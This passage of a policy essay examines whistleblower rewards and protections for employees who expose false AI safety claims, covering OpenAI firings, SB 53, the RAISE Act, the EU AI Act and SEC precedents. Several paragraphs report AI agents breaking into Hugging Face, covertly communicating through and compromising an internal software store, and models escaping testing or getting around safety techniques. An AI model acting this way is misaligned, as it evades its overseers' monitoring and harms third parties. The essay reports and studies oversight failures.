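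How much the employee takes also matters. A page of start and end times reveals little that a competitor could use, but a folder of model code might expose the employee to a lawsuit and put the public at risk if it leaked. Copying nothing and telling investigators which log to request may be safer, but it gives the company a chance to delete the log.

Whistleblowers often collect evidence under the government's direction. More than half of the relators in Kesselheim's study took an active part in the investigation, for instance by wearing a recording device or copying files that officials had asked for. An engineer who speaks to a lawyer or an agency before copying anything can get similar guidance and is less likely to take the wrong files.

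### What companies promise their own staff

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. They must send monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern and inform their officers and directors every quarter. Some companies had made their own promises before SB 53.

OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, which includes an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the company was not following it. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to bring complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising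 safety concerns in public.

Anthropic's channel is better suited to reports of false claims about process, because it specifically covers whether the company follows its policy. But the officer who receives the complaint also helps decide whether to release a model, and Schmolke and Utikal's experiment suggests that people report less to someone who gains from the misconduct. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel independent of executives and the legal department, preferably under the board's control.

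Reporting internally can also make a later report to the government less anonymous. Some relators in Kesselheim's study sued under seal, but their companies guessed who they were because they had already complained to a manager. An anonymous internal channel can reduce this risk.

### Why protection and rewards do different jobs

Legal protection can discourage a company from retaliating against an employee, which is the best result. If that fails, it can compensate the employee, but only after they have lost something, found a lawyer and proved that their report was the reason for the loss.

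In the earlier worked example, the employee expects to lose $1.8 million from retaliation and to gain $0.5 million from a reward. If the law fully compensated one in five victims of retaliation, the expected loss would fall to $1.44 million, still almost three times the expected reward. The law would have to fully compensate 72% of victims for the expected loss to equal the expected reward. One in five is roughly the share of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that end in a settlement or a ruling for the employee. That figure may be too pessimistic, since some of the complaints were presumably unfounded, but most settlements certainly don't compensate the employee in full.

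A reward can't replace protection from retaliation either. If a report has a 5% chance of leading to a sanction, about 95 out of 100 honest whistleblowers will receive nothing, and they may suffer just as much retaliation as the other five. Protection usually requires only that the whistleblower reasonably believed the report, so it can cover an engineer who was wrong, or who was right but couldn't persuade the authorities to act.

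Neither covers living expenses in the meantime. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest giving temporary financial or medical benefits to relators who are out of work during a case. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the nonprofit that Koch founded, already offers defence grants to AI employees and helps them find lawyers, some of whom work for free.

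## What has happened to insiders at AI companies

There is no public record of anyone receiving a reward for exposing a false AI safety claim. But several AI employees have spoken out since 2024, sometimes with serious consequences for themselves, and their cases give some idea of what a reward could have changed. Most warned about danger without accusing anyone of lying, so they would not have qualified for a reward. A few had information relevant to whether a developer was keeping its promises.

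### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Bullock and Arnold explain that the agreements would have indefinitely barred people from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI soon apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, so the threat to his shares seems to have passed, but he expected to lose them when he refused.

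A reward would probably not have influenced him. He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, which is not an accusation that it made a false statement. Even if he had known of a false statement, the money would have been hard to match. With the 5% chance of success and 20% share from the earlier example, an expected reward of $2 million would require a $200 million sanction.

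In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, a guilty company pays an employee to stay silent. OpenAI's terms cost OpenAI less than such a payment, because employees who refused them would lose shares they had already earned. The terms also covered all criticism, so OpenAI didn't need to know what a departing employee might reveal.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. According to the *Washington Post*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

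If the allegation about rewards is true, the agreements were meant to take away the payment that Congress had offered for reporting. The SEC can penalise such wording under Rule 21F-17, but the whistleblowers would get no award from a penalty as small as KBR's.

### Unkept promises and unheeded warnings

Jan Leike came closer to exposing a false process claim. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary published at the time, he said OpenAI had starved the team of resources and not honoured its pledge.

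An investigator could check much of this, because a company's computing systems record who used which machines and for how long. But OpenAI's pledge covered four years and Leike left after one, so the company could have said that most of the computing power was still to come. The pledge was also a statement about the future, so showing that it was fraudulent would normally require evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep it.

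Leike spoke out without a reward, and Anthropic hired him within weeks. A well-known researcher can evidently fall out with one developer and still work in the industry. A reward might matter more to a junior colleague who had the usage records but no other job offer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked on superalignment, took his concerns to OpenAI's board. By his account, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against the theft of its models and methods badly inadequate. He says he shared it with board members after a security incident and received a formal warning for doing so.

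OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, allegedly for leaking information. He says the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. His memo could have supported a claim for a reward only if OpenAI had described its security to investors or a government customer more favorably than the memo did.

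Two other OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report on the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no new security measures. Neither employee had permission to speak publicly, and the newspaper didn't name them.

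There were other warning signs. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, agents used an internal software store to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

The emails described a weakness, and reporting a weakness doesn't earn a reward. But they could be evidence of a false claim if OpenAI was telling the public, investors or customers at the time that it monitored its tests well. California's attorney general alleges that the company misled the public about its monitoring. After the SuperValu decision, dated emails to the people in charge would be valuable evidence of what they knew, at least in a False Claims Act case.

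These two seem the most likely of the insiders here to have acted differently if they could have earned a reward. They had documents, and their executives had already turned them down. But the SEC often takes years to investigate, and the break-in happened within months. To prevent it, an authority would have had to ask OpenAI for its monitoring records almost immediately.

### Warnings that no reward would cover

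Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Some signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to adopt four principles:

- Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested shares.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
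- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories complained that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), but they didn't ask for money. Their last principle goes further than Congress seems likely to go. Bullock and Arnold note that even the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups.

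In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a product policy executive in January who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false. The public record doesn't settle which account is right. In either case, her known objection was to a product decision, so she would have had no false claim to report. Researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic also quit with public warnings that February, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026).

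Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. His post on X saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" received more than 115 million views. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees receive their first shares after six (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). If he earned the median pay for an Anthropic engineer, those first shares were worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, before any rise in their value. He would have received many more shares if he had stayed longer.

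Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. No programme based on sanctions could therefore have paid him, and payment might have weakened his message. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He was more credible because he had given something up, though he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI.

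A payment would do less damage to the credibility of someone who reports a false process claim, because an investigator with the test logs doesn't need to decide whether the engineer who pointed to them was sincere.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

OpenAI fired three safety employees around the end of September 2026, days after signing a White House accord that called for outside evaluators: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

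OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details of any violation.

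Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They add that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni was working with other developers on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable to humans. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

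Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she could read because she had once helped with recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Press reports add details that could support either side. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had recent reason to worry about leaks, since police had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing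 messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them routinely, and they also erased any proof that the conversations were harmless.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

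The three may not count as whistleblowers, since they deny passing on secrets and haven't accused OpenAI of making a false safety claim. Nothing they say they did would have qualified for a reward, because an SEC whistleblower has to report to the SEC, and METR is a private nonprofit. For the same reason, they may have had little legal protection when they spoke to outside evaluators, even though OpenAI had assigned Korbak to speak to them.

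The dismissals could still affect whether other employees respond to a reward. Korbak and colleagues say that people still at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know the reasons can't tell which conversations are safe. If an employee in the earlier example put the risk of retaliation at 80% instead of 60%, the expected loss would rise by $0.6 million, and the sanction would have to be $60 million larger to make up for it.

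### Who exposed doubtful statements and late disclosures

Many of the allegations against developers in 2026 concern how they disclosed incidents. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) complain that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. They also accuse the company of keeping quiet about another incident, involving a German-language wiki, for weeks until outsiders found it. Altman responded to complaints about delay by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch's nonprofit helps AI whistleblowers, so he has an interest in the argument, but the order of the two Hugging Face announcements is easy to check.

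It is less clear when OpenAI learned of the break-in. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought against five AI developers, alleges that OpenAI did not discover it until days after it happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected unexpected behaviour and investigated it. Both accounts could be true if staff noticed the behaviour before they learned where the agents had gone.

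In August, Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. Both replied, but neither was transparent enough, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The October letter says OpenAI's 31 August reply left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

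The table lists eight episodes in which a developer was accused of, or admitted to, breaking a safety commitment or making a false, incomplete or late disclosure.

| Developer and date | Allegation or admission | Type | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Alleged: it didn't give a safety team the computing power it had promised | Process | Former employee |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Admitted: it finished a round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques | Process | The company |
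| OpenAI, February 2026 | Alleged: it released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards in its framework (OpenAI called the text ambiguous) | Process | Outsiders reading public documents |
| Google, February 2026 | Alleged: Deep Think ran on a newer model than the one Google named when asked about risk evaluations | Process | Outsiders reading public documents |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Alleged: it was late to disclose the Hugging Face break-in | Disclosure | The victim |
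| OpenAI, September 2026 | Alleged: it kept quiet for weeks about the incident involving a German-language wiki | Disclosure | Outside investigators |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Alleged: its reply to Congress left out employees' warnings about monitoring | Disclosure | Employees, through journalists |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Alleged: it took too long to detect and report a false tip that its model sent to Philadelphia police | Disclosure | The company |

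The police complained of a two-month delay in the last case, according to *Fortune*. The Platkin complaint lists other incidents, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library, but a hacking attempt is not in itself a false statement.

Employees exposed two of the six cases that remain after excluding the two Anthropic revealed itself. That is a third, compared with 17% in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud. The difference means very little, because if employees' true share were 17%, they would expose two or more of six cases about a quarter of the time by chance. Crediting the *New York Times* with the warnings about monitoring would lower employees' share to one in six, or 17%.

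These six are also not a representative sample. Five of them concern OpenAI, which attracts more press coverage than most developers, and three of those five come from the same few months of agent break-ins. Most are still allegations. Nobody has a complete list of developers' safety statements, or of the false ones, so the table can't show how often developers make false claims or what share of those claims employees expose.

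A skipped test, unlike a break-in, has no victim who may notice it and complain. In the two cases in the table where outsiders challenged a claim about process, they could work from published text, release dates and benchmark scores. Nobody in the table exposed a claim like the one about 300 hours of testing, which an outsider could not have checked. Either developers rarely make false claims of that kind, or the people who know about them have kept quiet.

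Outside evaluators don't appear in the table because it credits only whoever exposed a case first. Still, when OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in, their report revealed much more about its scale. But evaluators who depend on a developer for access can see only what the developer shows them.

OpenAI has also made a new claim that is hard for outsiders to check. On the day of the House Democrats' letter, it said its new monitoring system, run on a replay of the Hugging Face incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That result would be much less impressive if the employees who ran the replay had adjusted the system using data from the same incident, and they know whether they did.

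### How many employees would speak

Petitions offer some evidence of how willing AI employees are to speak openly. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues say 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Only 13 people had signed the "right to warn" letter two years earlier.

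The increase suggests that many more employees are now willing to criticise the industry under their own names, but signing a petition is much safer than accusing an employer of lying. A signatory reveals nothing confidential, and a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people at once. An engineer who reports that a test took 60 hours, not the 300 the company claimed, may be one of only five people who could have known, and is therefore easier to identify.

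Researchers could more directly measure willingness to report with a survey that describes the 300-hour case to AI evaluators and asks what they would do. Different versions could vary the size of the reward, the chance of staying anonymous and whether evaluators could report to someone outside the company. Feldman and Lobel's experiment suggests that respondents would overstate their willingness to report, so the differences between versions would be more useful than the overall share who say they would. The answers of employees on work visas, who have more to lose, would be worth presenting separately.

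## Which false AI safety claims existing rewards already reach

Existing whistleblower rewards cover some false AI safety claims. Whether an employee can earn a reward depends mostly on whom the company misled.

Suppose the developer in the 300-hour case has a safety framework that requires 300 hours of testing before each release. Its specialists do only 60, and the company writes, "We completed the testing our framework requires." An employee who reports this false claim might earn millions of dollars if it misled investors, but nothing if it misled only the public. The table shows whether existing rewards cover the claim when the company makes it to each of eight audiences.

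| Audience | Law | Largest sanction | Reward? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in a listed company | Federal securities law | No fixed total; a court can fine a company as much as it gained | Yes | Showing that investors would have cared |
| Private investors | Federal securities law | The same, if the company can pay | Yes | Employees may not know what managers told investors |
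| A federal agency that buys the model | False Claims Act | Three times the loss, plus up to about $28,600 per false claim | Yes | Connecting the test to the payment |
| The public and regulators in California | SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | Exception for honest and reasonable statements |
| The public and regulators in New York | RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No | Not in force until January 2027 |
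| The EU's AI Office | AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | Broadly worded duty to test |
| Consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Usually no fine for a first violation | No | Showing that the claim affected consumers' choices |
| The White House | None (voluntary accord) | None | No | No legal duty |

### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic filed its offering documents on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The base offering raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. If Anthropic now misleads its shareholders about something material, the SEC can bring a case and pay a whistleblower who reported it.

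The misleading statement can appear outside a financial document, such as on a company's website. SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers broke into, published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules and access controls. The SEC sued in 2023, alleging that SolarWinds didn't follow these practices and that its staff knew. In July 2024 a federal judge let that part of the case continue because investors, as well as customers, could read the website. The judge threw out the claims based on press releases and blog posts because they praised the company's security in terms too general to mislead an investor.

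By the same reasoning, a false number in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports could be a securities violation, even though the company writes them mainly for people interested in safety. The precedent is fairly weak, since the ruling came early in the case and the SEC dropped the suit in November 2025. But it matters to anyone seeking an SEC reward, because Risk Reports describe safety procedures in much more detail than a prospectus normally does.

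### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). They include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Very few of the published extracts could be false in the way the 300-hour claim is.

Some safety claims describe a company's purposes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's legal structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety, and describes a trust created to help ensure responsible management. No test log could prove that Anthropic lacks such a commitment. The filing is more precise about who controls the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1%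 of the votes on most other matters. These statements could be false, but a lawyer could check them against the company's charter without an insider's help.

Other passages are conditional. Anthropic warns that misaligned models "could undermine" its work and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Such a warning can still mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of user data as only a possibility when it knew a developer had already misused it. If Anthropic's evaluators had already recorded a decline in their ability to measure alignment, "may decline" could also be misleading. There is no evidence that they had. Anthropic also disclosed some related bad news, including that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques. It also covered models that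 escaped testing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026).

The filing does contain factual statements about Anthropic's work that an employee could compare with internal records. It says the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. But these are mostly admissions that make the company look riskier, so Anthropic has more reason to understate them than to invent them, and vague words like "increasingly" make understating them easy.

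Neither Nolan nor Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a passage stating that Anthropic completed a particular safety test. The closest thing to a checkable promise may be about outside evaluators working inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept these evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. An employee would know whether the evaluators had arrived and what they could see. Nobody can accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise on the other proposals until the whole industry adopts them.

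Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He may be right, but an employee would have a hard time turning a complaint about tone into an SEC case. The prospectus carries the standard cover notice that the SEC has not judged its "accuracy or adequacy", so a false sentence could easily get through the agency's review.

### Companies that raise money privately

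The ban on securities fraud also covers private companies. Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app, and raised more than $42 million from investors. In April 2025 the Justice Department and the SEC accused him of telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did it by hand. Prosecutors said the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero.

An employee who reports a case like this can qualify for an SEC award on the usual terms, but may have more trouble finding the false statement. Shareholders in a listed company rely largely on public documents, while private investors may rely on a slide presentation, a folder of confidential documents or a phone call. The log engineer knows that the test took 60 hours but probably hasn't seen the slide that lists 300, and the fundraising staff who wrote the slide haven't seen the logs.

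The SEC may also struggle to collect penalties. A start-up that has spent its investors' money can't pay a large penalty, which limits the whistleblower's award. This should be less of a problem at the largest private AI developers.

### Federal customers

The False Claims Act offers a reward if the developer sold its model to the government and the testing mattered to the sale. A whistleblower who relies on a claim on the company's website has to connect it to a request for payment, for instance through a contract that requires the developer to follow its safety framework.

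A low contract price can limit the reward. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access to their models for $1. Three times the loss on a $1 sale is $3, so a relator would need a contract at an ordinary price or have to rely on the penalty for each false claim.

Anthropic may have few new federal contracts under which it could make false claims. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. Employees could still sue over earlier contracts, usually for at least six years after the false claim.

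### State laws and the EU's AI Act

SB 53 fits the 300-hour example better than any other American law. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played. Catastrophic risk includes giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, according to Latham & Watkins, so a false account of the 300-hour test would clearly be covered, though a false account of tests for other harms, such as harm to users' mental health, probably would not.

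A developer can also be penalized for failing to follow its framework, even without lying about it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Skipping the test and then claiming to have done it could therefore be two violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million.

Late changes to the bill made it much weaker. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

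New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue those that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated these amounts down from $10 million and $30 million. Neither state gives whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

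The EU's AI Act has a much larger maximum fine, which for a company of Anthropic's size is 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter alone would be about $500 million. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and document the results. Skipping a test could therefore break the law even if the developer never claimed to have run it. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and it can also fine a company for responding to its requests with misleading information.

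The Act doesn't set a number of hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that spells out the duty more fully, but much of the detail still comes from each company's own framework. An engineer with the logs could help the AI Office show that a company had broken its framework, but wouldn't be paid for it.

### Consumers and the White House accord

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it doesn't have to prove that they meant to. Almazora reports that the agency has an open inquiry into Anthropic. But the FTC doesn't pay whistleblowers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, though it can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an earlier FTC order. It would also have to show that the false claim was likely to affect what consumers did, and people who use a chatbot to write emails may not care how long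 specialists tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

State consumer laws can be harsher. California's law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users. The state's suit over the Hugging Face break-in seeks civil penalties from OpenAI, but an employee who helped the state would not be entitled to a share of them.

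On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Trump called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They promised four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and its supporters describe it as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep relying on the industry to regulate itself.

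No agency can fine a company just for breaking the accord, so there is no money to share with a whistleblower. But a company that lied about complying could break other laws. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for moving personal data from Europe to America. If a signatory told investors that independent auditors had examined its latest model when nobody had, an employee could report the lie to the SEC and claim an award. The accord may still create opportunities for rewards, because companies will want to announce that they have complied.

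### What regulators have punished so far

American regulators have brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. Most concern what a product could do rather than how the company had tested it. The table lists five settlements from 2024 and 2025.

| Company and agency | What the agency alleged | Money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC | It claimed to use clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, but didn't | $225,000 |
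| Global Predictions, SEC | It falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay, FTC | It advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one | $193,000 |
| IntelliVision, FTC | It said it had trained facial recognition software on millions of faces, but used images of about 100,000 people | None |
| Presto Automation, SEC | It said its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but most orders needed human help | None |

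IntelliVision's alleged claim most resembles the 300-hour claim. The company allegedly exaggerated how much work had gone into its product, and a customer couldn't have discovered that by using it. DoNotPay's case also partly concerned a test that hadn't been done. But neither company was accused of lying about a procedure meant to prevent a disaster. None of the five settlements came near the SEC's $1 million threshold, so an employee who had exposed the conduct behind any of them would have received nothing.

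The SEC has imposed much larger penalties over safety claims outside AI. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it misled investors about the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Among other things, the SEC objected that Boeing's chief executive had assured the public that nothing slipped through the aircraft's certification process, even though he had seen evidence of problems with it. This is the best precedent for an SEC case against an AI developer because it involved a false statement about a safety procedure by a company whose product could kill people.

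With the 20% share and 5% chance of success from the earlier example, a $200 million sanction would give an employee an expected reward of $2 million, slightly more than the $1.8 million expected loss from retaliation. However, Boeing's statements followed two crashes and a worldwide grounding of the aircraft. If a skipped AI test had harmed nobody, the SEC might ask for much less or not bring a case.

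### Would investors have cared?

Under securities law, a false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. In a passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic warns that any safety-related controversy or incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business". This warning makes materiality easier to prove, because the company could hardly argue later that its shareholders didn't care whether it ran its safety tests.

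At least one large investor has said it cares about safety. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps manage the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to postpone its share sale until it had dealt with safety and governance concerns, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. But many other people bought the shares after Anthropic had warned them about human extinction. A defence lawyer would argue that 240 missing hours of testing would not have put those buyers off.

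The best answer is probably that honesty would have cost the company sales. If the framework forbids a release before the test is complete, an honest company would have had to delay the model. A delay of even a few weeks could cost a leading developer billions of dollars in sales, and investors care about that. The argument is much weaker if the framework lets managers release a model after a shorter test, or if the specialists could have finished the missing hours of testing over a weekend.

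### Who has to have known

If whoever wrote the safety report copied the 300-hour figure from a plan, the company published a false statement even though no individual lied. Whether the company can escape a penalty depends on the law.

A whistleblower suing under the False Claims Act has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was at least reckless about whether it was true. The SEC can rely on negligence, as it did in Boeing's case, if the company made the statement while selling securities. Otherwise the SEC generally needs to prove intent or recklessness, so an error in a prospectus is easier to punish than the same error in a report published when the company isn't selling securities. The European Commission can also fine a company for negligence.

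SB 53 is more lenient. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer would say it trusted the plan. The state could reply that a reasonable company checks its logs before publishing a number about biological weapons, and a court might accept either argument.

An employee can settle the question by complaining before publication. If the log engineer emails the report's author that the true figure is 60, and the company publishes 300 anyway, it can no longer claim an honest mistake. The email is also evidence for a later case under any of these laws. An engineer who fears being fired may still prefer to go to the SEC first.

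### Changing the promise before breaking it

A developer that wants to skip a test without lying about it can remove the test from its framework. Frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April. By 8 July the company had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months. Many revisions are presumably harmless or improve a policy, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see that something has changed.

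SB 53 allows such changes. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and update them if necessary, according to ZwillGen. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it. A developer could apparently drop the 300-hour requirement on 1 March, release a model after 60 hours on 10 March and publish the new framework on 30 March without breaking that rule. Until then, the public would still see the 300-hour requirement.

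During those weeks, the developer would have to be careful what it told investors. If it said on 10 March that it had completed the 300 hours, the statement would be false whatever the framework required by then. If it said only that it had "followed our framework", the statement might be literally true but still misleading, because investors could see only the old version. An employee who knew the date of the internal decision could be very useful to the SEC in such a case.

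If a federal agency's contract names a particular version of the framework or sets out the 300 hours itself, the developer can't rewrite the requirement without the agency's agreement. Agencies that buy AI models could therefore bring many more safety claims under the False Claims Act by writing the tests into their contracts.

### Where the rewards stop

An employee can already earn a reward for exposing a false claim about testing if it misled investors or a federal agency that paid for the model. California and New York have their own False Claims Acts, which pay people who expose false claims for state money. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act punish false safety claims more directly but don't reward the people who report them, and the same will be true of the RAISE Act from January.

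A single false statement can fall under several laws. If Anthropic published a false test result in a Risk Report, an engineer could send the evidence to the SEC and to California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53. A successful SEC case might earn the engineer an award, and the SEC can also pay a share of what some other authorities collect using the same information. But the SEC's rules count a state attorney general's case only if it is criminal. SB 53's penalties are civil, so they would not increase the award.

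The gap is widest at a private developer that has no government customers and has told its investors little about its tests. If it publishes the 300-hour claim only in the safety report that SB 53 requires, the engineer can prove a violation of state law but cannot collect a reward for it. An engineer who exposed the same claim at a publicly traded developer could receive up to 30% of what the SEC collected.

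## Designs for a reward programme covering AI developers

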